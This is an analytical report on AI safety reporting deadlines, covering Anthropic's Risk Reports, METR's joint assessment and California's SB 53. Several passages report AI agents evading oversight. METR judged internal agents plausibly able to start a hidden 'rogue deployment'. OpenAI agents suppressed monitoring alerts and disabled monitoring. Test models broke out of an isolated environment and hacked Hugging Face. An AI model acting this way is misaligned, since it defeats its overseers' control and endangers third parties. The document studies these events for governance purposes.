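| Release trigger that counts limited releases | 7 April | 42 |
| Report every 90 days, with no event trigger | 25 May | 90 |
| Release trigger that counts only general releases | None | No report due |

Charnock and colleagues set no deadline in days for reporting a significant change, so the only firm date under their rule is the 90-day backstop. The purely quarterly rule does badly in this case because the new model arrived just after a report. Under the 14-day limit, which is less than half the 30 days Anthropic allows itself for some internal models, the regulator would have had a report four weeks before the public announcement.

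Requiring the report before internal use looks best in the table, apart from the rush it would cause. Waiting means relying on results from the previous model. Mythos Preview was a larger step than Anthropic's previous releases, so Anthropic gave less weight to its good experience with earlier models. The case for waiting is therefore weakest for models that are a large step beyond earlier ones, which are also the models that matter most. Anthropic's 24-hour review suggests a workable compromise, in which a company tests a model briefly before staff use it widely and reports within two weeks.

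Charnock and colleagues concede several problems with their proposal. Their event trigger relies on developers to monitor themselves, though the 90-day limit fits the quarterly summaries that California already requires. They leave a precise definition of "significant change" to future work. Such changes may also be frequent, which would strain a company's staff and give them a reason to rush or to report improperly.

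The definition may get harder to write as models improve. Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company relied more on noisy trends and its staff's impressions. If a trigger depends on such judgements, honest colleagues could disagree about whether a report is due. The 90-day limit at least caps how long that disagreement can delay the report.

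Besides revealing unannounced products, a report could show competitors how a company uses AI in its research. If the report showed a large shift of computing power towards internal research, competitors might speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a general summary, sometimes after a short delay, and sharing the details with regulators or outside reviewers. They note that Anthropic has already disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview.

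Adding a section on internal deployment to each system card would be less work than writing separate reports. OpenAI does this, although the section in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes up less than a page. Charnock and colleagues prefer separate reports because a system card is likely to cover only the internal work that went into the model being released. Relying on system cards would also have left GPT-6.1 Astra without a report.

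They suggest four things to disclose first:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it would respond to them
- how far internal models are ahead of public ones in areas that matter for risk
- what safeguards are in place
- how much of the work on training frontier models a human expert reviews

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6.1 Astra mention the first two but give no figures. Quarterly reporting of the last would be especially useful, since a steady fall in human review could make a company much riskier even when it has no new model to announce.

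### METR's check from outside

A report on internal models is hard to verify because outsiders cannot try the models. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a false statement would leave a written record that regulators could use later. This offers some protection, but only if someone discovers that the statement was false.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how they used those models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

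This assessment did not require any company to release a model. It covered the first 20 days in which Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, so METR may have seen an early version weeks before the announcement. A joint assessment also reduces one disadvantage of openness, which is that a company reporting alone on its unreleased models helps its competitors and gets nothing in return. Four competitors took part in this one.

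METR can also find problems that a company doesn't know about. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Even an honest report written by Anthropic alone could not have disclosed them.

The public still sees only part of the evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it published, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR partly makes up for this by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful because METR has seen the full text, and a company could not credibly give the same assurance about itself.

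The assessment is, however, a much weaker trigger than a legal deadline. It was a pilot covering one month, and METR lists it among its work for March to June, so its findings could have been up to three and a half months old when published. Any of the four companies could decline to take part in another round, and xAI was not in the first.

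## Anthropic's Risk Reports: a report every three to six months

Anthropic has promised to publish a report on the risks of its own models at least every six months, whether or not it has released anything. This is a more lasting commitment than METR's pilot. For nearly two and a half years, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), set deadlines for testing models, but outsiders could not check whether the company met them. Anthropic added a deadline for publishing only in February 2026.

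### From three months to six

Under the first RSP, of September 2023, Anthropic had to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also had to test every three months, to catch improvements that came from fine-tuning or better tools instead of a larger training run. The tests supported a promise, still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic could break that promise without knowing it if it tested too rarely.

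The 2023 policy also required a buffer, with tests that gave warning while a model's effective compute was still one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model that had just passed could then grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still be below that level by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). Google's alert thresholds work on the same principle.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed several lapses. It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic admitted that its staff could not yet predict such a buffer with confidence. It judged that these lapses posed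 minimal risk.

Version 2.0 of the policy doubled the interval to six months. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the three-month deadline had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. It also says that the three extra days had produced better evaluations. Version 2.0 also dropped the fixed buffer and called for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the results.

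Anthropic doubled the interval after being three days late, but poor testing was a bigger problem than the delay. A badly run test can miss a dangerous ability, and another badly run test three months later will probably miss it again. Still, Anthropic loosened the buffer at the same time, and the buffer and frequent testing had each partly made up for weakness in the other. If nobody can say how far a model is from the dangerous level, frequent testing is the main protection against finding out too late. The timing was also unlucky, because AISI estimates that task length has doubled about every four months since late 2024.

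Outsiders know about the three days only because Anthropic told them.

### Two triggers that add up small changes

Versions 2.0 to 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment once effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Both thresholds were relative to the last comprehensive assessment, not the previous model.

Suppose Anthropic assesses a model and then builds three successors, each with 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before. No single step is large, but together they multiply effective compute by 1.6³, or about 4.1, so the third successor needs a full assessment. The six-month clause also covered accumulated improvements that are hard to measure in compute, such as better tools for using an already trained model.

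The six-month clause would usually have applied before the compute clause. Anthropic's current policy illustrates a normal pace of progress with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes 12 × ln 4 / ln 9 months, or about 7.6 months. At 81-fold annual growth, Anthropic's example of doubling the normal rate of progress, the compute clause would apply after 3.8 months. Pairing the two clauses was therefore sensible, since the six-month clause covered ordinary progress and the compute clause guarded against a sudden acceleration. Effective compute grows in jumps, when a new model arrives, so one unusually large training run could also have triggered the compute clause.

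### A deadline for publishing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and introduced Risk Reports. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publish one every three to six months. Only the six-month limit constrains the company, since nobody would object to a report after two months.

Each report describes the situation as of a coverage date at most 30 days before publication. Version 3.4 introduced the coverage date. Anthropic says that it wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months, and that this is easier if staff don't have to add last-minute changes. The company may include later information but does not promise that this information is complete.

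A Risk Report must cover every model that is publicly deployed on the coverage date. It must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined by publication that the model could pose significantly greater risks of two kinds than the models in an earlier Risk Report. One is high-stakes misalignment, in which a model with wide access to important systems sabotages them. The other is automated research and development, in which AI does so much of the research that progress speeds up dramatically. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition.

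An internal model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons isn't grounds for including it in a Risk Report, presumably because Anthropic finds its own staff easier to trust and supervise than the public. The contractors' unfiltered chats are a reason to doubt this.

In each report, Anthropic must also discuss cases in which its protections changed or fell short of what it had previously described, and any goals for improving safety that it missed. If it began using an in-scope internal model between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. This review of the past is the largest difference from a system card, which is about a new model and gives its writers little reason to revisit past judgements.

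Anthropic acknowledges that Risk Reports and system cards overlap considerably. Their timing differs because, under the policy, a new model does not require a new Risk Report. In its recommendations for the wider industry, Anthropic similarly says that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so a company would not have to write a new one for each release.

### Analyses between reports

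Six months is a long time to wait for news of a much more capable model, so two events require Anthropic to publish an off-cycle analysis of that model alone:

- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. For this purpose, the relevant risks include chemical and biological weapons.
- It determines that an internally deployed model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those of every model it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

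Anthropic probably added the second trigger in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, seven weeks after the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. The policy in force when staff began using the model had only the release trigger, and the summaries of versions 3.2 and 3.4 list no change to this rule. In its summary of version 3.3, Anthropic says only that it "refines our approach to off-cycle updates". If the second trigger had existed in February, and Anthropic had recognised the extra risk on the first day of staff use, it would have had to publish by 26 March, 12 days before it did.

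The 30 days run from the date Anthropic determines that a model is significantly riskier, and the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. Suppose staff start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic makes the determination on 15 April. The analysis would be due on 15 May, 75 days after the model went into use. Such delays are realistic. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it had not always recognised at once when its model development sped up sharply, and might fail to do so again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (2026).

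The off-cycle rule also leaves out safeguards, since both of its triggers concern models. If Anthropic finds that a protection it described in one report has stopped working, the policy lets it wait until the next report to explain this. A failure discovered the day after a report comes out can therefore stay unpublished for six months, unless a law requires earlier disclosure. A filter that is switched off may matter more to someone relying on the earlier report than a somewhat better model does.

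System cards also make it harder for a new model to trigger an off-cycle analysis, because Anthropic compares the model with everything it has publicly analysed, including in system cards. If it released ten models in a row, each slightly better than the last and each with a suitable card, none might be "significantly more capable" than its predecessor. The public would still have ten analyses, but the fuller assessment of all the changes together would have to wait for the next Risk Report.

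### The record since February 2026

| Publication | Published | Coverage date | Days since last Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 February | None under the old policy | Before the first |
| First Risk Report | 24 February, apparently | None under version 3.0 | First |
| Alignment Risk Update on Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | None required | 42 |
| Second Risk Report | 14 August | 15 July | 171 |

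Anthropic describes the February document as the first Risk Report under version 3 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February. Any error in the publication date is therefore at most a few days, and correcting it would shorten the interval slightly.

Anthropic narrowly kept both limits in August. It published ten days before the six months would have run out on 24 August. It also made full use of an allowance to leave out the 30 days before publication, which it had given itself only 37 days earlier. Without that allowance, the report would have had to cover Claude Opus 5. Anthropic therefore met a limit that it had just relaxed, though this isn't sinister, because anyone would find it hard to add a new model to such a long report in three weeks. Only one interval has been completed, which is a very short record. The next report is due by 14 February 2027.

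The April analysis of Mythos Preview was on time too.

The February report on Opus 4.6 was written under Anthropic's previous policy and shows why thresholds make awkward triggers. That policy required a detailed case about misalignment once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and had become more subjective than it would like. For that reason, it had already promised a sabotage report for every frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. With a fixed schedule, reports are due regularly, and nobody has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold or clearly exceeded an earlier model.

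### What the August report added

The best evidence for the schedule is that people learned things in August that they would not have learned from any launch. Zvi had been sceptical of periodic reports but wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new information that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He found almost all of the report meaningfully new. This is only one reader's view, and he makes it conditional on Anthropic not leaving out the worst. But it counts against the worry that a company on a fixed schedule will mostly copy its last report.

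Some of the new information was about two models that Anthropic had not released. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely, even among its own staff. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic intends it only for internal use.

Anthropic also revised its earlier judgements. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also changed its February assessment of known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, because the filters had already been off for contractors then without the company noticing. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic is less confident in it because models now score near the top of the best tests.

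The correction to the February assessment is the most useful of these findings. The published rating had been too favourable for almost six months, and no new model had caused the error. A company required to report only on its latest release would have had no obvious occasion to correct it.

### Who decides what is significant

Both off-cycle triggers and the scope of the Risk Reports depend on the word "significantly". The policy gives no test or margin for what counts as significant, and Anthropic makes that judgement.

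Model 2 is a hard case because it looks like a routine improvement on one measure and a larger one on another. It is 1.5 points ahead on an index of general capability, which Zvi equates to about a month of progress and suspects is an underestimate. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The research test is more relevant because automated research is one of the risks that the rule for internal models addresses.

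Anthropic said that Model 2 was not as large a jump as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If that jump is the standard for "significantly", the standard is very high, because Zvi thinks the jump equalled several release cycles. Anthropic described Model 2 in August anyway, so the public did not need the off-cycle rule to learn about it. If the company had started using the model in late August, the same judgement could have determined whether anyone outside heard about it before February.

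The old fourfold rule left less room for this kind of dispute. When Anthropic revised the policy in 2024, it said it was moving away from fixed measures because its most accurate tests change often, and tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or raise false alarms. But a number could still serve as a minimum and leave the company free to report sooner. The policy already sets a similar minimum by automatically including models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research, though Anthropic decides what counts as large-scale.

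Some employees can challenge these decisions. Those who receive the unredacted report can raise concerns about it, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. About once a year, Anthropic will also pay an outside party to review whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer could ask when the company first had evidence that an internal model was significantly riskier and how long it took to decide. The review covers only procedure, so it may not settle whether the decision was right.

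### A rule the company can rewrite

The RSP is voluntary. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's governance. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect but does not have to give advance notice. Under this procedure, the company could extend the six-month limit a day before it ran out. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so the policy changed four times between the first Risk Report and the second.

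Anthropic publishes a changelog, and for most versions a marked-up copy, so readers can trace changes with some effort, but the summaries can leave out a good deal. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) found that the company had dropped a promise to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. The main version history did not mention the removal, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Readers had to do a similar search in May 2026, when a single line covered the change to off-cycle updates, though Anthropic was probably making that rule stricter.

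Version 3.0 drew heavier criticism for dropping Anthropic's commitment to hold back unsafe models regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi argued that the company had broken promises that people relied on, though he thanked it for saying so openly and in advance. In a second post, he described flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle.

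*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more favourable. GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It values the Risk Reports for their transparency and hopes other companies will adopt them, but worries that some will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also points out that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself.

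The criticism of version 3.0 applies more to the promise to pause than to the reporting rule. A company that stops development can lose its place in the market, and it loses more if rivals continue. Publishing a report every six months takes staff time and causes some embarrassment, whatever rivals do. The reporting promise is therefore easier for Anthropic to keep, and a missed date would be obvious. Competition could more easily weaken the reports' content than their schedule, for example by leading Anthropic to redact more.

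Outside review would help with GovAI's concern about self-reporting, but the policy rarely requires it. A full external review is mandatory only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may also ask for one, though Zvi notes that it had not done so for the August report. METR examined that report anyway and, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. In the same report, Claude also reviewed the misalignment assessment and raised some objections, but a company's own model is no substitute for an independent reviewer.

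### The threshold of November 2026

On 5 November METR published an analysis based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. It concluded that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. If that is right, a six-month gap between reports in 2026 covers about as much progress as a twelve-month gap would have in 2025. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report "in the coming weeks" that would include where the company stood in relation to the RSP.

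Five days later, Anthropic updated the filing for its share sale. The 2 November version had warned that the company might be approaching its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The 10 November version treated the threshold as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026). Investors and the public could therefore read this news 96 days before the next Risk Report was due, in a document that Anthropic had to file for a different purpose.

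Crossing the threshold does not by itself make a report due. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, with AI as a plausible main cause. If Anthropic based its judgement on a particular model already in internal use, the off-cycle rule could have required an analysis by about 10 December. If it based its judgement on expectations of future models, as Playtech's account suggests, there was no such model to analyse and the 30-day period never began. In either case, a later Risk Report on a model that crosses the threshold will need a full external review if Anthropic significantly redacts the report.

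The episode partly contradicts Zvi's prediction that a company whose model crossed a threshold in an apparently harmless way would reword the threshold or otherwise get around it. Anthropic did reword this one in April and July. In July, for instance, it specified that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research a great deal while overall progress stayed constant. But it then treated the revised threshold as met shortly before selling shares, when it had reasons to prefer a calmer message. It also had legal reasons to be frank with investors, so the episode may be better evidence about securities law than about voluntary policies.

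On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also called for a law requiring companies to assess a frontier model's risks before they begin training it or using it internally (Mathur, 2026, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Anthropic's own reporting rule requires nothing that early. While the pause lasts, a rule tied to general releases would require nothing new from Anthropic, but the Risk Report is still due by 14 February.

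## California, New York and Illinois: several reporting clocks in one law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets reporting deadlines that companies cannot change, unlike the deadline Anthropic set for itself. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and ties reporting to model releases, calendar intervals and specific events. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Two of the deadlines depend on phrases that the law leaves developers to interpret.

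### Six duties, six deadlines

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains these duties:

| Duty | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Deployment of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | At or before deployment | The public | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | The calendar | Every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Large frontier developers |
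| Incident report | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers |
| Urgent incident notice | Discovery that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | All frontier developers |
| Review of the safety framework | The calendar | At least once a year | None | Large frontier developers |
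| Publication of a changed framework, with a justification | A "material modification" | 30 days | The public | Large frontier developers |

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can exceed this threshold after its first training run. If the first run used 8 × 10^25 operations and later training added 3 × 10^25, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply.

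A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that first passes that figure in 2026 takes on the extra duties in January 2027. Until then, its transparency reports need only basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer's reports must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report.

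These definitions would have settled some of the disputes of 2025. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could hardly have postponed a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model experimental while offering it to students. Claude Mythos Preview would probably count as deployed on 7 April 2026, even though Anthropic wrote that it had not released the model, because Anthropic's partners were using it to defend their own software. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached customers, so only the duties on internal use and incidents could apply to it.

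The computing threshold would also have settled whether GPT-4.1 was a "frontier" model, provided outsiders could learn or estimate how much computing power OpenAI had used. But the threshold will become outdated as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model a year later with a third of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model.

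California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send the Legislature its recommended changes. The department must consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model is covered, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

### "Substantially modified"

Once a model is over the threshold, its updated versions are too, because the computing power used for the original counts toward their total. The developer has to decide whether each update is a "substantially modified" version that needs a new report.

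SB 53 does not define the phrase. It requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it determines that a model has changed enough. A smaller frontier developer does not need a framework, so it does not have to write down a test.

The large developer's own test then becomes binding, because the law requires it to comply with its framework and forbids materially false statements about whether it has. A company that writes a precise test can therefore break the law by ignoring it, while one that promises a report "when we judge the change to be significant" has committed to very little. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard for these frameworks. Companies thus have the same reason to write vague frameworks as they do to write vague safety cases.

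SB 53 lets a developer compare each update with either the previous version or the last version it reported on. If the developer chooses the previous version, even a precise test can miss a series of small updates.

It is also unclear whether changes around the model, such as new tools or weaker filters, count as modifications. The company could argue that the model itself was the same, although a framework could rule out that argument by explicitly including such changes.

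A fixed number in the law would have the same drawbacks that led Anthropic to move away from fixed measures, but the Legislature could set a simpler minimum, such as requiring a report whenever a company gives a model a new name or version number. Outsiders could easily check compliance, although a company might avoid the requirement by updating its models without renaming them.

### "Another reasonable schedule"

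The quarterly summaries are the only regular reports to a government office that SB 53 requires about models used inside a company. A large developer must send them every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing.

The law doesn't define "reasonable". The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) repeats the wording without explaining it on its filing page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The developer doesn't need the office's approval for its schedule. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, could presumably ask a court to find a schedule unreasonable, but until a court does so, the developer decides what is reasonable. Delaney and colleagues fairly describe the three months as a "suggested" cadence.

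With a one-month lag, the information in a yearly summary could be 13 months old before the next one arrived, compared with four months for a quarterly summary. If task length kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 9.5-fold over 13 months, so a yearly schedule would be hard to defend as reasonable. A six-month schedule matched to a company's published risk reports would be easier to defend, because the company wouldn't have to write two versions of the same analysis.

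Even a strict three-month schedule would not guarantee current information, because developers must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and SB 53 sets no deadline for assessing these risks. A company's framework must describe how it assesses them, but if it does so only twice a year, every second quarterly summary could contain nothing new. The law also sets no cutoff date for what a summary must cover. A summary sent on 30 June could describe tests from early April and leave out a model that staff began using in May.

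Whether California learned of Claude Mythos Preview before the public did could have depended on when a quarterly summary happened to be due. If one was due on 31 March, five weeks after staff began using the model, the state could have learned of it a week before the public announcement. If Anthropic had filed one the day before staff began, the next would have been due in late May, about six weeks after the announcement. Under SB 53, a developer should review its protections before using a model extensively inside the company, but beginning such use does not trigger a report.

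The law would be stronger if it set a default interval of three months, a maximum of six, and a limit on how old the information may be. The state should also publish each company's schedule. That would reveal no trade secrets, and the public would at least know when a summary was due.

### Changes to the framework

Because the framework defines "substantially modified", a company can change when its reports are due by editing the framework. The company then has 30 days to publish a material change. A developer could raise its threshold for a new report on 1 June, release an updated model without a report on 15 June, and publish the new threshold on 1 July. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter, since the company must publish a new version by the day that version takes effect.

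The larger weakness is that the law asks for a justification and not for a list of changes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much this matters. The study collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it affected one of six things:

- what the commitment covered
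- the threshold or trigger
- who had to act
- how strongly the company was bound
- what it would disclose
- what followed from a result

Zhu then asked whether readers could learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. xAI published no account for any of its four pairs, so the results rest on the other eight, with 392 material changes. The accounts left out 118 of these changes. For another 134, they mentioned the commitment or its general type but not how it had changed.

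Under the strict standard, both groups count as unidentified, which gives (118 + 134) / 392, or 64%. Someone who reads a company's announcement therefore has roughly a one-in-three chance of learning what happened to a commitment that changed. Under the lenient standard, only the first group counts, which gives 118 / 392, or 30%.

Several of the changes concerned the timing of tests and reviews. When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, it announced that it would publish Risk Reports every three to six months, but did not mention in the announcement that it was dropping its rule requiring a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Naver disclosed more when it dropped its rule of testing every quarter or after a sixfold improvement, saying in a press release that it was replacing its performance-based criterion.

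Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In the 2026 version, it promises to do so at least every twelve months. The changelog describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without mentioning that reviews would be half as frequent. SB 53's yearly review was meant as a minimum, but Microsoft seems to have cited legal requirements as a reason to do less than it had voluntarily promised. This is one case, and the law may have made other companies more careful.

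Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, or moved them to another document. The share falls to just under half when the 173 new commitments are included. Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Under the strict standard, they left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were nearly equal (33% and 30%), so companies often hinted at the weakenings but left out the details.

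There is no sign yet that SB 53 has helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three pairs completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. With so few pairs, the increase means little, and Zhu does not claim that the law caused it.

An important limitation of the method is its reliance on Claude models. One helped with the first round of coding, other runs of Claude models did all the reliability checks, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. Two of the checking models agreed only moderately with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partly announced or unannounced, scoring 0.59 and 0.60 on a standard measure of agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The models may also share blind spots, and some of the documents they judged came from Anthropic, their developer.

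When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The strict rate is 49% if each section of a framework counts once, instead of each commitment. It seems safe to conclude that companies leave out a lot, but the exact proportion is uncertain.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. A marked-up copy of the old version would do this automatically. Zhu tested this on Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes. The marked-up copy showed all five, while the two written summaries did not identify two of them under the strict standard.

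An important change can also get lost in a marked-up copy among hundreds of corrections to spelling and layout, and readers may not be able to tell whether a commitment has become stronger or weaker. A short list of material changes alongside the copy would solve most of this. The extra work is a weak objection, because it is small compared with writing a safety framework. A better objection is that companies would argue about which changes are material, but readers could use the marked-up copy to judge for themselves.

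Readers also need access to old versions of a company's framework. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose promises about updates closely follow the wording of SB 53. It issued four versions between 19 December 2025 and 24 July 2026, each with a changelog entry, but removed the first three from the website that hosts the framework. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic says it changed but cannot check it. SB 53 does not require companies to keep superseded frameworks online, and adding that duty would create very little work.

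### When an incident becomes reportable

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, starting from the day it discovers the incident, not the day the incident happens. If a model evades its developer's monitoring on 1 March and staff find out on 1 June, the report is due on 16 June. This is partly unavoidable, since developers can't report incidents they don't know about, but it means that a company with poor monitoring has fewer deadlines to meet.

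The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

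OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That looks close to the fourth category. Whether it started the 15-day clock depends on whether the agents used deception and whether the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would judge this first, and could reasonably take some time to investigate.

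The law lets a developer amend its report later, which reduces the pressure to have a complete account within 15 days. It also lets members of the public report incidents and protects employees who report violations. Employees are probably the best check on whether a developer meets the incident deadline, since they may be the only people who know when it discovered the incident.

### The first year of filings

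Most of what California has received remains confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports and the summaries on internal use from the state's public records law. Cal OES's page does not give the number of filings.

From 1 January 2027, the office must report yearly on the incidents it has reviewed, combining the information and removing the companies' names. An incident reported in January 2026 could therefore take a year to appear, and readers might be unable to tell which company was involved or whether it reported on time. The law requires no such report on the quarterly summaries, so the public may never learn whether companies sent them on schedule.

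The public can at least check whether developers meet the deadline for transparency reports. Grok 4.5 is an obvious case to check because it seems to have launched in July 2026 without a system card. That alone does not prove a breach, because the company could have published the required information in another document, and the duty applies only if the model exceeded the computing threshold.

California's first major lawsuit against a frontier developer concerns safety and honesty more than late reporting. On 16 November 2026, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack in which models it was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory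 faces the same challenge and that it had been open about its efforts to address the problem.

The case suggests that the confidential filings have not given the state a full picture. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced that, before suing, Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI for more information about incidents and risks. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that his office then complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, so the scope of the problem was still not fully known. The filings may have been too brief, or the incidents may have fallen outside SB 53's definition. Bonta's office may also not have seen everything, because the Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to the internal-use reports to staff who need them.

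### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53. Delaney and colleagues call the text of the two laws "substantially identical", and both set a three-month deadline for internal-use summaries but allow another reasonable schedule. The main difference in timing is in incident reporting. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident had occurred.

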